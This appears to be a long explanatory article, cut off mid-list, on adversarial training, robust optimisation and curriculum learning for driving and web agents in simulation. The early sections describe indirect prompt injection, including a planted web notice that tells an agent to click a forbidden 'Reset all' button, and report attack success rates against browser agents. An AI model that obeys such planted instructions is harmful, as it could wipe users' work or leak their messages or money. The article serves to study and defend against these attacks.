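# Adversarial training, robust optimisation and curriculum learning for agents in simulated safety-critical scenarios

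## Agents, dangerous scenarios and the need for simulation

Adversarial training, robust optimisation and curriculum learning are methods for preparing an artificial agent for situations in which a wrong move causes serious harm. In this field, an agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and so changes what it observes next, such as a self-driving car, a robot, or a language model that works through a web browser. Agents seldom meet their most dangerous situations in ordinary use, so developers simulate those situations and train agents on them. The three methods determine what goes into the simulated training, and much of the research is about whether the skills learned there carry over outside the simulator.

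A self-driving car is on a motorway when a driver in the next lane, a few metres ahead, swerves in front of it and brakes. The software has perhaps a second to brake, steer or do both. If it brakes too hard, the lorry behind may hit the car, and steering away is safe only if the other lane is empty.

In the second case, *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) had a language model fill in web forms in a browser, following records and rules on the page. Partway through one task, a notice appeared with an instruction to click "Reset all", a button the task prohibited the agent from using. The untrained model clicked it immediately and failed. After training, the same model completed the form without clicking the button, although the notice was visible for five actions. The model could not have succeeded by ignoring the whole page, because the page also contained the values it needed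 for the form.

Both are safety-critical scenarios, meaning simulated situations in which a wrong action causes serious harm. A wiped form is a mild example, but the same trick could make an agent with access to a mailbox or bank account send out private messages or money.

### Agents, policies and returns

Researchers usually model such cases as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of step-by-step choices that consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a reward and a discount factor. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) define one for driving. The state covers the motion of the agent's car and the vehicles around it, as well as the road layout. An action sets the acceleration and steering. The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, which depends on the physics of the car and how the other drivers behave.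 The process is "Markov" because the present state and action are enough to determine these probabilities, without the earlier history. After every step the agent receives a reward, a number that encourages progress along the route and heavily penalises a collision or leaving the road.

The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one run, with later rewards usually discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

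Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is typically a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision penalty of −100 fifty steps ahead counts as about −60 now, so braking early to avoid the collision raises the discounted total.

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to choose its actions. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, and a training algorithm adjusts the network to make those followed by high returns more likely. Nobody has to specify the correct action for each moment, which is useful in a cut-in, where several responses may be safe.

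The web agent fits the same scheme. It acts by filling a field, selecting an option or clicking a control, and the next page is its next observation. In Hashmi and colleagues' set-up, a run ends when the agent sends a closing message or after twelve actions. A second language model then judges whether the agent completed the task, and the reward is +1 if it did and −1 if not. The Markov model is an idealisation in both cases, because cameras do not show what the other driver intends and a web page may not show who wrote the notice.

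### Planted instructions and attack success rates

The notice in the browser is a prompt injection, an instruction meant to divert an agent from its user's task and placed in content the agent reads. Security researchers often call this "indirect" prompt injection. Google, which published a scan of the public web for such text in April 2026, contrasts it with the direct kind, in which users themselves type manipulative text into a chatbot. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, trace the weakness to how developers build applications on language models. The developer's instructions and third-party text reach the model in a single stream of natural language, with no reliable marker of where the instructions stop and the data begin.

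The usual measure of the danger is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. Researchers calculate it in two ways, which can give very different results. One way is to count each attempt separately. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 (roughly 3%) succeeded. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%.

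The other way is to fix a number of attempts, k, and measure the share of scenarios in which at least one succeeds. VentureBeat took an example from the documentation of Claude Opus 4.6, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026 and has since replaced. Against an agent operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards, an attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the rate within k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and 17.8% would grow to 79% after eight attempts. The actual rate rose much more slowly, probably because the attack nearly always fails in some scenarios and succeeds early in others.

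The attack success rate can also be low when an attacker is persistent. Anthropic tested browser agents against an adaptive attacker, one that adjusts its attacks to the defended agent it faces, and allowed it 100 attempts per environment. Across all attempts, 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. This figure doesn't show in how many environments at least one attack succeeded.

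### Why ordinary data is not enough

Fatal crashes are too rare for developers to rely on a driving agent learning from them in ordinary use. The United States had 1.02 traffic deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the first half of 2026, or one in about 98 million miles, according to *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a release from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency. A test fleet of a hundred cars, each driving 15,000 miles a year, would take about 65 years to cover that distance. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) describes testing in natural traffic as economically prohibitive for this reason. Staging dangerous events instead requires closed tracks, spare cars and trained drivers for every variation, and nobody can ethically provoke near-crashes among people who have not agreed to take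 part.

Existing recordings do not fill the gap because they contain too few dangerous interactions. Most of the recorded cases are common and low-risk, as Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Lamarck's Driving School*.

Liu and Feng (2022) give a statistical reason in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* why more data of the same kind helps less than one might expect. A training algorithm averages over many driving samples to estimate the direction in which to change the policy. Suppose that only a small share ρ of the samples, the critical ones, provides information about safety. The other samples contribute zero on average, but each adds random noise. Liu and Feng show that the variance of the estimate from all the data is then at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that counts only the critical samples. The result assumes that critical and non-critical samples make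 contributions of the same typical size, which they consider plausible early in training. If ρ is one in a million, ordinary training needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision.

The obvious remedy is to train only on the critical samples, but this requires identifying them first. Liu and Feng argue that the policy needs near misses as well as crashes, since only the two together show which actions make the difference between them. Much of a recorded crash may also be uneventful driving that carries no information about safety.

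Planted instructions are rare on the web too. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. They searched for known phrases and then checked the matches by hand, so they would have missed attacks worded differently. Many of the injections were crude, and the most common template was a demand for random numbers. Google also found few advanced attacks in its scan, though its malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. An agent that learned only from ordinary browsing would therefore see few attacks and hardly any advanced ones. The low average is also less reassuring than a low crash rate, because an attacker can put the instruction where a valuable agent will read it.

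### What a simulator supplies

A simulator takes the agent's action and returns the next observation. Developers can start a run a second before another car cuts in, repeat it a thousand times with that car a little closer or further away, and let the agent crash. *BranchDrive* (2026) argues that simulation lets researchers study rare and hazardous situations without exposing road users to risk.

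Simulators differ in how they produce the next observation. CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, renders its streets with a game engine. Others rebuild scenes from recorded drives. A growing number use a world model, a neural network that predicts what the agent would observe next. In *X-World 1.6* (2026), the policy receives images from several cameras and produces an action or a planned path. The simulator moves the car accordingly, and the world model generates the policy's next images. Each run begins early enough for the policy to perceive the critical event and respond. Hashmi and colleagues use a world model of web pages in the same way. It predicts the page that follows a click, and an attacker can instruct it to insert a notice into that page.

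In closed-loop simulation, the agent's actions change what happens next, whereas open-loop evaluation scores the agent on fixed recordings. If the human driver in a recording braked at once when another car cut in, an agent that would have braked half a second later loses a few points for the deviation, but the next frame still shows the safe gap that the human created. The agent never has to deal with the smaller gap that its own delay would have left. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) identifies this as a structural reason why the two kinds of test disagree, because open-loop tests score the policy in states the expert reached, while closed-loop tests score it in states that result from its own actions. Open-loop scores also often penalise safe alternatives to what the human did, and they usually leave out the reactions of other road users.

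Open-loop scores can rank policies in the wrong order. *LaWanle* (2026) cites a closed-loop benchmark of 28 kinds of driving event in which the best of 20 learned policies succeeded in 62% of cases, against 81% for a planner with hand-written rules. Gains in open-loop score did not reliably lead to gains on this benchmark. Open-loop scores are still somewhat useful as a proxy that needs little computation, especially when they take collisions into account.

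Many tests fall between the two. In the first version of NAVSIM, a popular driving benchmark, the policy plans once and the simulator plays the plan out for a few seconds in a scene that does not react, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop. *DriveE2E* (2025) generates fresh observations for the agent but moves the other vehicles along their recorded paths. The traffic stays realistic until the agent departs from what the original driver did. If the agent brakes earlier, a lorry following its recorded path behind will drive into it. Simulated drivers that react to the agent avoid this problem, but their behaviour may be unstable or unrealistic.

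*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* points out that a simulator that faithfully reproduces natural traffic also reproduces the rarity of crashes. A person or an algorithm therefore has to choose which scenarios to simulate.

### Three methods and one training loop

Robust optimisation chooses the policy that performs best under the worst conditions in a stated set, called the uncertainty set. Ordinary training instead seeks the highest average return, and one fatal cut-in has little effect on an average over millions of uneventful miles. For the cut-in, a developer might specify a gap of between 5 and 40 metres and braking by the other car of anything up to full force. The guarantee covers only the conditions in the set. A narrow set may leave out the accident that later happens, while a very wide one includes crashes that nobody could avoid,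 and the safest policy for those may be to drive very little.

In adversarial training, developers train an agent on situations or attacks chosen to make it fail. They cannot try every case, because even a modest uncertainty set holds too many combinations of speed, gap and timing, and a planted notice can be worded in endless ways. They therefore leave the choice to an adversary, a learned or programmed opponent. In the driving work of Mei and colleagues, the adversary alters the paths of nearby vehicles in a traffic scene to lower the current policy's return. The adversary of Hashmi and colleagues writes an instruction and picks the step at which it appears. However, an adversary rewarded for crashes can easily earn that reward by producing crashes that no driver could escape. The return is then equally bad whatever the agent does, so the agent learns nothing about avoiding accidents and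 may become too cautious to be useful. To counter this, Mei and colleagues steer the adversary towards solvable scenarios, which at least one available policy could get through safely.

Curriculum learning orders or weights training scenarios by how much the agent can currently learn from them. Hashmi and colleagues have their agent attempt each task several times and learn from the differences between its attempts, so it learns nothing from tasks it always or never completes. They train a separate model to write tasks and reward it mainly by the formula 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the agent's success rate. This score falls from 1 for a task the agent solves half the time to 0 for one it always or never solves. The curriculum has to keep changing because p changes as the agent improves. Mei and colleagues predict the current policy's chance of success in each scenario without running the scenario,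 and their full system needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the methods they compared it with.

These pieces fit into one training loop. The developer first defines which situations are possible. The adversary searches them for scenarios where the current policy does badly, and the developer's constraints exclude unsolvable ones. The curriculum sets how often each remaining scenario appears alongside ordinary driving or ordinary web tasks. The agent acts in closed-loop simulation, and the training algorithm updates the policy from the returns. Some of the old attacks now fail, so the adversary searches again. The order varies between projects. Hashmi and colleagues spend three rounds on task difficulty alone, then freeze the curriculum and spend three more alternating between the adversary and the agent. In those later rounds, the agent trains on a mix of new attacks, attacks from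 earlier rounds and clean tasks.

Ye and colleagues argue that a scenario's risk and difficulty are only proxies for how much training on it improves driving. They trained policies on competing mixtures of scenarios and kept the mixtures that produced the best driving, which reduced the loss in performance by up to 25% compared with their baseline. This method requires a lot of computation because each mixture can be evaluated only after a policy has trained on it.

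### Four meanings of "carries over"

An agent that performs well in the training loop can handle the adversary and scenarios it trained on. The claim that its robustness carries over can mean any of four further things, each of which needs its own test on scenarios, attackers or domains held out from training.

1. To a new attacker. The simulator stays the same, but the attacks come from an opponent that took no part in training. Hashmi and colleagues used Kimi-K3, a much more capable model than their own adversary, and their agent's completion rate under its attacks rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. That is a real gain, and it still leaves more than two tasks in three unfinished.
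2. To new scenarios in the same simulator. Here the roads, traffic or tasks are new. The same agent's completion rate without any attack rose from 74.9% to 81.3% on 150 tasks distinct from those it had trained on.
3. To another simulator or to recorded real events. This begins to probe the simulation gap, the difference between how a simulator behaves and how the real environment behaves. When Hashmi and colleagues served their test pages in a real browser, success rose from 25.6% to 44.4% after the curriculum stage. They ran no attacks there, so the result concerns skill at the task and leaves resistance to injections open.
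4. To real operation, meaning public roads with other people on them, or live websites with real users and real attackers. *X-World 1.6* describes closed-loop testing and training for driving policies but gives no quantitative results from the road.

Success at one level does not imply success at another. A web agent may resist a new attacker on forms like those it has seen, but then obey a crude instruction in an email. A car may handle every cut-in that one simulator can produce because it has learned a quirk of that simulator's drivers. Evidence also accumulates most slowly in real operation. Liu and Feng cite estimates that a driving system must cover hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to establish that it is as safe as a human driver.

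## Robust optimisation: choosing the worst case to prepare for

Consider two driving policies. Policy A follows the traffic closely and makes good progress, so its return is 10 per run in ordinary traffic. If another car cuts in, A has too little room to stop and its return is −100. Policy B keeps a larger gap, so it is slower and its return in ordinary traffic is 8. If another car cuts in, B brakes hard and its return is −10.

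Let P stand for the environment, meaning the probabilities of everything that may happen in it, and R(π, P) for the expected return of policy π in that environment. The average objective of ordinary reinforcement learning is then:

maximise over π: R(π, P)

If cut-ins occur in a fraction q of runs, A averages 10 − 110q and B averages 8 − 18q. At a rate of 1%, A averages 8.9 and B averages 7.82, so ordinary training favours A.

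Now suppose that the 1% comes from a simulator and the real rate could be as high as 5%. With an uncertainty set U in place of the single environment P, robust optimisation has a max-min objective:

maximise over π: the minimum over P in U of R(π, P)

Both policies do worst at a rate of 5%, where A averages 4.5 and B averages 7.1, so B is better in the worst case. They perform equally well at about 2.2%. The choice therefore depends on whether the set extends past 2.2%, and upper limits of 4% and 6% lead to the same choice.

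Researchers call this distributionally robust optimisation, because each member of the set is a probability distribution over outcomes. It is less cautious than preparing for the worst single outcome, which here would mean assuming that a cut-in always happens. It is more cautious than domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random but still maximises an average.

### Robust Markov decision processes

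A real drive involves many decisions, each affecting the next. A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but its transition probabilities are known only to lie within a given set. The idea dates from 1973, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) collects the main results.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the Bellman equation defines the value of a state as the expected reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the state that follows. The robust Bellman equation adds a minimum. In its simplest form it is:

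v(s) = max over a, min over P in U(s,a), of Σ P(s′) · [r(s,a,s′) + γ v(s′)]

Here v(s) is the value of state s, U(s,a) is the set of possible transition probabilities after action a in that state, and the sum runs over the next states s′. The agent assumes the most damaging transition probabilities in U(s,a) for each action, then chooses the action with the best worst-case value.

Take a state in which another car is ahead in the next lane. The agent can stay close, as A does, or drop back, as B does. Suppose the square bracket, which covers the immediate reward and everything after it, is 10 for staying close if the other car keeps to its lane and −100 if it cuts in. For dropping back, the values are 8 and −10. With a cut-in rate of up to 5%, the inner minimum is 4.5 for staying close and 7.1 for dropping back. The robust value of the state is the larger of these, 7.1, so the robust action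 is to drop back.

Robust value iteration solves the equation for all states together. It starts with a guess for every value, computes the right-hand side, uses the results as the next guess and repeats. Each sweep multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.99 about 460 sweeps reduce it at least a hundredfold.

### Rectangular sets and why they make the problem solvable

The equation uses the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. This gives the right answer only if these probabilities can all hold at the same time. A set that allows every combination is called (s,a)-rectangular, because in a rectangle any horizontal position can be combined with any vertical position. An s-rectangular set also treats the states independently, but it can link the probabilities for different actions in the same state.

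For example, an animal in the road may run left or right, and the car must swerve left or right. In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the animal's direction may depend on the car's action, so in the worst case it always runs into the car's path and no policy helps. In an s-rectangular set, the developer can require the animal's probabilities of running left and right to be the same whichever way the car swerves. A car that picks either side with equal probability misses the animal half the time, whatever the animal's probabilities are. An s-rectangular problem may therefore need a randomised policy, whereas an (s,a)-rectangular one always has a deterministic optimal policy.

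Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider the adversary allowed by an (s,a)-rectangular set unrealistically powerful. In their stock control example, it can make demand low whenever a shop orders a lot and high whenever it orders little, although customers know nothing about the order. This objection is weaker in traffic, where other drivers see and react to what the agent's car does.

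Linking the actions makes each step harder to compute, because the algorithm has to solve a small game between the agent and the adversary in every state. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents algorithms for many common ambiguity sets that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than those for ordinary Markov decision processes.

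Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large instance in reasonable time. Grand-Clément presents a proof based on the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once:

1. Each town is a state, and the traveller has no choice of action. The reward is 1 whenever the traveller is at the starting town and 0 elsewhere.
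2. The adversary chooses the probabilities of moving along each road. Those leaving a town must add up to 1, and so must those arriving at it. The second condition ties the states together, so the set is not rectangular.
3. To keep the return low, the adversary delays the traveller's homecoming for as long as possible. With n towns, the average time between visits to the start cannot exceed n steps.
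4. The return falls to its lowest conceivable value, 1/(1 − γⁿ), only if the traveller always comes home after exactly n steps. That is possible only if a round trip through every town exists.

An algorithm that always computed the worst-case return quickly could therefore also quickly determine whether such a round trip exists, a problem known to be NP-hard.

Rectangularity is also close to the weakest assumption that makes the state-by-state method valid. Grand-Clément shows that the robust Bellman equation gives the right answer for all rewards, starting states and discount factors only if the set, extended to include all mixtures of its members, is s-rectangular. Other methods may still work for particular families of non-rectangular sets. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular $L_p$ Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the hardness proofs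 need sets with many separate linear constraints. They study sets that limit only the total deviation from a reference model and develop a method for evaluating policies on them.

### Why rectangular sets can make policies too cautious

A rectangular set allows the worst case to occur on every part of a trip at once. Suppose a trip has ten stretches of road, and the returns of A and B apply to each. The cut-in rate is 1% on a normal stretch and 5% at roadworks, and the developer knows that at most two stretches have roadworks but not which ones. In the worst case, A collects 8 × 8.9 + 2 × 4.5 = 80.2 over the trip and B collects 76.8, so A is better. A rectangular set cannot limit roadworks to two stretches, so it has to allow them on all ten, which the developer knows is impossible. A would then collect 45 and B 71, so the robust choice switches to B.

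Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sphere inside a cube. The sphere stands for environments whose total deviation from the reference model is limited, and the cube is the smallest rectangular set that contains them. At the cube's corners, every state deviates by the maximum amount at once. In two dimensions the circle fills 79% of the square, but in ten dimensions the sphere fills only 0.25% of the cube. The cube makes a policy cautious because the adversary chooses environments at the corners, which are the least plausible in the set. The extra volume alone would not have this effect, since a max-min objective takes no account of how much of the set is harmless.

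One remedy is to give the adversary a budget, such as two deviations from the reference model per trip. Grand-Clément describes how to make the step-by-step method work again for this version by including the number of deviations so far in the state. The agent then has to know that number, but a car that sees another driver cut in cannot observe whether the probability of a cut-in had been 1% or 5%.

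Another remedy uses knowledge of where the uncertainty comes from. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Liu and Xu, 2025) treats the environment as a mixture of known components and allows only their proportions to vary. Suppose calm drivers cut in on 0.5% of runs and aggressive drivers on 5.5%. If one driver in ten is aggressive, the overall rate is the familiar 1%. If the share of aggressive drivers could rise to 30%, the cut-in rate could rise to 2%, and A would remain the better policy. This approach avoids environments that no mixture of drivers could produce, but it depends on having the right components, because the worst case leaves out any kind of driver not included among them.

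### Conditional value at risk

Developers can also guard against bad outcomes without naming a range of cut-in rates. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average of the worst outcomes up to a chosen share, such as the worst 5%. With the cut-in rate back at 1%, the worst 5% of runs consists of the 1% with a cut-in and another 4% in ordinary traffic:

- For A, the average is (1 × −100 + 4 × 10) / 5 = −12.
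- For B, the average is (1 × −10 + 4 × 8) / 5 = 4.4.

B is clearly better under CVaR, although nobody has questioned the 1% cut-in rate. CVaR is nevertheless equivalent to a max-min objective with a particular uncertainty set. Averaging over the worst 5% of runs gives the same result as letting an adversary multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/0.05 = 20, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. The adversary raises the cut-in rate from 1% to 20%, at which A averages −12 and B averages 4.4. By the same reasoning, A would be better only if the average covered more than about the worst 46% of runs.

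Over a long drive, it matters whether the developer applies CVaR to the total return or at each step. With the total return, the adversary can make any run at most 20 times as likely. Its choices in different states share this limit, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular. Applying CVaR at each step produces an (s,a)-rectangular set and an ordinary robust Bellman equation, as Grand-Clément shows, but the adversary can use the factor of 20 again at every step. It can therefore make two consecutive outcomes up to 400 times as likely, which brings back the excessive caution of rectangular sets.

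### An adversary that pays for changing the odds

A hard limit treats all environments inside the set alike and ignores all those outside it. A softer method lets the adversary choose any probabilities but charges it for moving away from the original ones. The usual charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For original probabilities P(x) and altered probabilities Q(x) of each scenario x, it is:

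KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x)/P(x))

Let R(x) be the policy's return in scenario x. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

Σ Q(x) R(x) + τ KL(Q‖P)

where τ, the temperature, sets the price of changing the probabilities. The probabilities Q(x) must add up to 1, and a Lagrange multiplier μ enforces this. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each Q(x) is zero:

R(x) + τ [log(Q(x)/P(x)) + 1] + μ = 0

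Solving for Q(x) gives

Q(x) = P(x) exp(−R(x)/τ) / Z, with Z = Σ P(x) exp(−R(x)/τ)

The optimal adversary therefore weights each scenario by exp(−return/τ), where τ is the temperature, and divides by Z so that the weights add up to 1. Substituting the resulting distribution Q into the adversary's objective gives −τ log Z, which a robust policy should maximise.

For A at temperature 50, the cut-in has a weight of 0.01 × exp(100/50) = 0.074 and ordinary traffic has a weight of 0.99 × exp(−10/50) = 0.811. The cut-in probability is 0.074/(0.074 + 0.811), or about 8.4%. Against B, it rises only to about 1.4%, because a cut-in causes B a much smaller loss and the adversary gains little by making cut-ins more likely. The table shows the effect of other temperatures.

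| Temperature | Cut-in probability against A | Cut-in probability against B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% | 8.84 | 7.82 |
| 50 | 8.4% | 1.4% | 6.14 | 7.78 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 5.8% | −54.0 | 7.51 |

A high temperature strongly discourages changes, so the score is close to the ordinary average. It is roughly the average return minus 1/(2τ) times its variance, which mildly penalises unpredictable results. As the temperature falls, larger changes are allowed and the score approaches the return in the worst scenario. The ranking of A and B reverses at a temperature of about 86. The temperature has the same units as the return, so a developer who doubles all the rewards must also double the temperature to keep the same degree of caution.

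The formula also covers an adversary with a hard limit on the KL divergence. The limit then determines the temperature, as the dual formula in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) shows. A limit of 0.041 lets the cut-in rate rise from 1% to 5%, which corresponds to a temperature of about 67 against A and 11 against B.

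A developer can run the current policy on a batch of scenarios and give the bad runs more weight. ADV-0, a training method for driving agents, uses this kind of reweighting to select dangerous traffic. However, if the simulator never produces a cut-in, reweighting cannot make the adversary produce one at any temperature, because a probability of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Chen and Si, 2026) contrasts KL sets with sets based on total variation or Wasserstein distance, which do not have this restriction. Total variation measures how much probability moves from some outcomes to others, and Wasserstein distance also counts how far it moves. With a total-variation limit of 0.04, the adversary could introduce cut-ins at a rate of 4% even if the simulator contained none.

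### What the guarantee covers

If the real environment lies in the chosen set, B's expected return in the example is at least 7.1. This guarantee applies to the average over many runs, so B's return is still −10 in any run with a cut-in.

When developers build the set from data, they can attach a probability to the guarantee. The chance that the policy achieves its guaranteed return is at least the chance that the set contains the true environment, a result Grand-Clément includes as an exercise. Suppose a test fleet records one cut-in in 100 runs. A standard 95% confidence interval for the rate extends to about 5.4%, so the robust choice is B. With ten cut-ins in 1,000 runs, the estimate is still 1% but the interval extends only to about 1.8%, so the robust choice is A.

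More data of this kind reduces only the uncertainty due to chance. The interval applies to the traffic in which the fleet drove, and another city may have a rate of 6%. Covering such a change requires a wider set, based on a judgement about how different the new city may be.

The value of the guarantee also depends on how well the reward is designed. A policy can earn a high return by making fast progress even if it crashes too often, so some developers set a separate safety limit. Suppose the limit is an average loss of 1 per run from cut-ins. At a cut-in rate of 1%, A just meets it, since 1% of 100 is 1. At 5%, A's loss is 5, while B's is 0.5. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) study how to maximise the worst-case return while also meeting such limits in the worst case. In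 their grid-world experiment, a method that ignored uncertainty about the environment could break the limit in the worst case, whereas their robust method stayed within it.

Developers often turn a safety limit into a penalty and adjust its size until the policy complies. In an ordinary Markov decision process, under mild conditions, the right penalty gives the same best value as the limit itself. Ma and colleagues found that this may not hold in robust problems. They constructed a two-state example in which no penalty gives the same best value as the limit. Their algorithm works with the limit directly.

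### The case for and against worst-case planning

The main argument for worst-case planning is that the developer often has no data from the place where the agent will work. Liu and Xu start from this situation, in which the agent learns in one environment and has only the belief that the next one will be similar. The possible losses are also lopsided. Choosing B instead of A insures against a higher rate, and it gives up a known 1.08 per run if the rate stays at 1%. Choosing A gives up 2.6 per run if the rate turns out to be 5%, and 7.2 if it is 10%.

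However, the robust policy gives up some return in exchange for protection on every run, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. If the set is too wide, the robust choice may be a third policy that leaves the car parked and always has a return of 0. This happens once the set includes cut-in rates above 44%, where B's average return falls below zero. The max-min objective also ignores how likely each environment is. A developer who is 99% sure that the rate is 1%, but leaves 5% in the set to be safe, gets the same policy as one who is almost sure that it is 5%.

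Both arguments depend on how well the developer can bound the danger. In the example, worst-case planning is valuable if there are good reasons to think the rate could reach 5% but not 50%. If nobody can justify an upper limit, the choice of set determines the outcome and the mathematics adds little. CVaR and the KL penalty also require this judgement, because someone has to choose the share of bad outcomes or the temperature.

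### How much data robust learning needs

Theorists have made rapid progress on determining how much data it takes to find a nearly optimal robust policy. They usually assume a finite number of states and actions and a simulator that can sample a next state for any state-action pair. With N such pairs, rewards between 0 and 1, and a permitted shortfall in return of ε, ordinary reinforcement learning needs N/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

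The number of extra samples that robustness requires depends on how the developer measures the size of the set. For KL sets, the best earlier upper bound was N/(p(1 − γ)⁴ε²), where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability in the simulator. With p = 1% and γ = 0.99, this bound is 10,000 times the ordinary requirement. Wang and colleagues lowered it and extended the lower bound to sets of every size. For the KL limit of 0.041 from the cut-in example, again ignoring constants, their results imply a requirement of between about 4 and 42 times the ordinary one.

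A larger set does not always require more data. When the KL limit is very small, robust learning needs no more data than ordinary learning. When the limit is at least log(1/p), or 4.6 for p = 1%, the adversary can make the worst possible outcome certain. The learner then only needs to find out which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are, and about N/p samples suffice.

With total variation, robust learning can require fewer samples than ordinary learning. Wang and colleagues cite an optimal bound of N/((1 − γ)²ε²) multiplied by the smaller of 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ), where δ is the limit on how much probability may move. For δ = 0.04 and γ = 0.99, this is a quarter of the ordinary requirement. Fewer samples are enough because an adversary that can send any state to the worst one with probability δ makes the values of the states more alike, so the learner has smaller differences to estimate.

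For s-rectangular KL sets, Li and colleagues reduced the bound's growth from quadratic to linear in N. Lu and colleagues obtained the same linear growth for agents that run indefinitely and aim to maximise long-run average reward, with weaker assumptions than earlier work about how the states connect.

These bounds do not directly apply to an agent that drives from camera images or reads web pages, because it rarely meets exactly the same state twice. They also count simulator samples, which are easier to collect than real driving data, and assume the uncertainty set is given. For such agents, developers usually cannot compute the inner minimum exactly, so many approximate it with a learned adversary.

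## Adversarial training: an opponent that learns with the agent

A learned adversary is a second policy that acts in the same simulation as the agent and learns by reinforcement learning to lower the agent's return. With such an adversary, the worst-case objective becomes:

maximise over π: the minimum over ν of R(π, ν)

Here ν is the adversary's policy and R(π, ν) is the agent's expected return when it faces that adversary. The uncertainty set is now every environment the adversary can create with the powers the developer gives it. An adversary that can choose the move that is worst for the agent in every state resembles a rectangular set and can make the agent too cautious for the same reason.

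A learned adversary may fail to find the worst environment and cannot create a worse one, so it can only underestimate the danger. In the cut-in example, suppose the rate can go up to 5%, but the adversary has only learned to raise it to 2%. Policy A then averages 7.8 and policy B 7.64, so training favours A, even though B does better in the true worst case (7.1 against 4.5). A high return against the training adversary may therefore mean either that the agent is robust or that the adversary is weak.

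### Robust adversarial reinforcement learning

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced the best-known version of this method, known as RARL, in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a simulator's errors as missing forces. If a real floor has more friction than the simulated one, for example, this acts like an extra force against the movement of the robot's foot. A robot that has learned to withstand well-chosen pushes should also cope with the wrong friction or mass.

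The agent and the adversary play a zero-sum game. At each step, both observe the same state and choose an action. The agent receives a reward r and the adversary receives −r. Finding the equilibrium of this game exactly is far too expensive for such robots, so RARL alternates between the players:

1. Both policies start as neural networks with random weights.
2. The training algorithm freezes the adversary, runs the agent against it and updates the agent to raise its return.
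3. It then freezes the agent and updates the adversary to lower that return.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 500 rounds in most of the experiments.

The experiments used five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. In the hopping task, the adversary could apply force only to the robot's foot. It learned to push horizontally against the robot's movement while the robot was in the air, and to counteract gravity and reduce friction while the foot was on the ground.

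The developer controls how cautious the agent becomes by limiting the adversary's force. A limit of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning. A higher limit concentrates training on worse runs, much as CVaR does when it averages over a smaller share of runs. If the limit is too high, the adversary can always stop the agent from completing the task.

Pinto and colleagues compared RARL with the same learning algorithm without an adversary. In tests without disturbances, RARL's best policy had a higher return on the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner (5,444 versus 5,093), and on a two-legged walker (5,854 versus 5,418). Its return was about 1% lower on the hopper and a swimming robot, and equal on the pole. When the researchers changed the mass and friction without retraining, RARL had the higher return for most combinations on the hopper and the half-cheetah.

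Later tests of this kind were less favourable to a single adversary. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) scaled the hopper's mass and friction by factors between 0.7 and 1.3. The average return was 1,094 after training with one adversary and 1,182 after training with none. In a harder test, with different friction on different parts of the body, training with the adversary raised the return from 472 to 913. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect their results differ from those of Pinto and colleagues because their adversary altered the robot's motor commands, whereas Pinto and colleagues had chosen by hand where the forces would act. RARL is still used. For instance, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) applies it to small unmanned aircraft.

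### What the adversary controls

The adversary's powers determine what the agent can learn to withstand. Developers have given it control of several parts of the simulation:

- Forces on the body, as in RARL, prepare a robot for pushes, wind and errors in the simulated physics.
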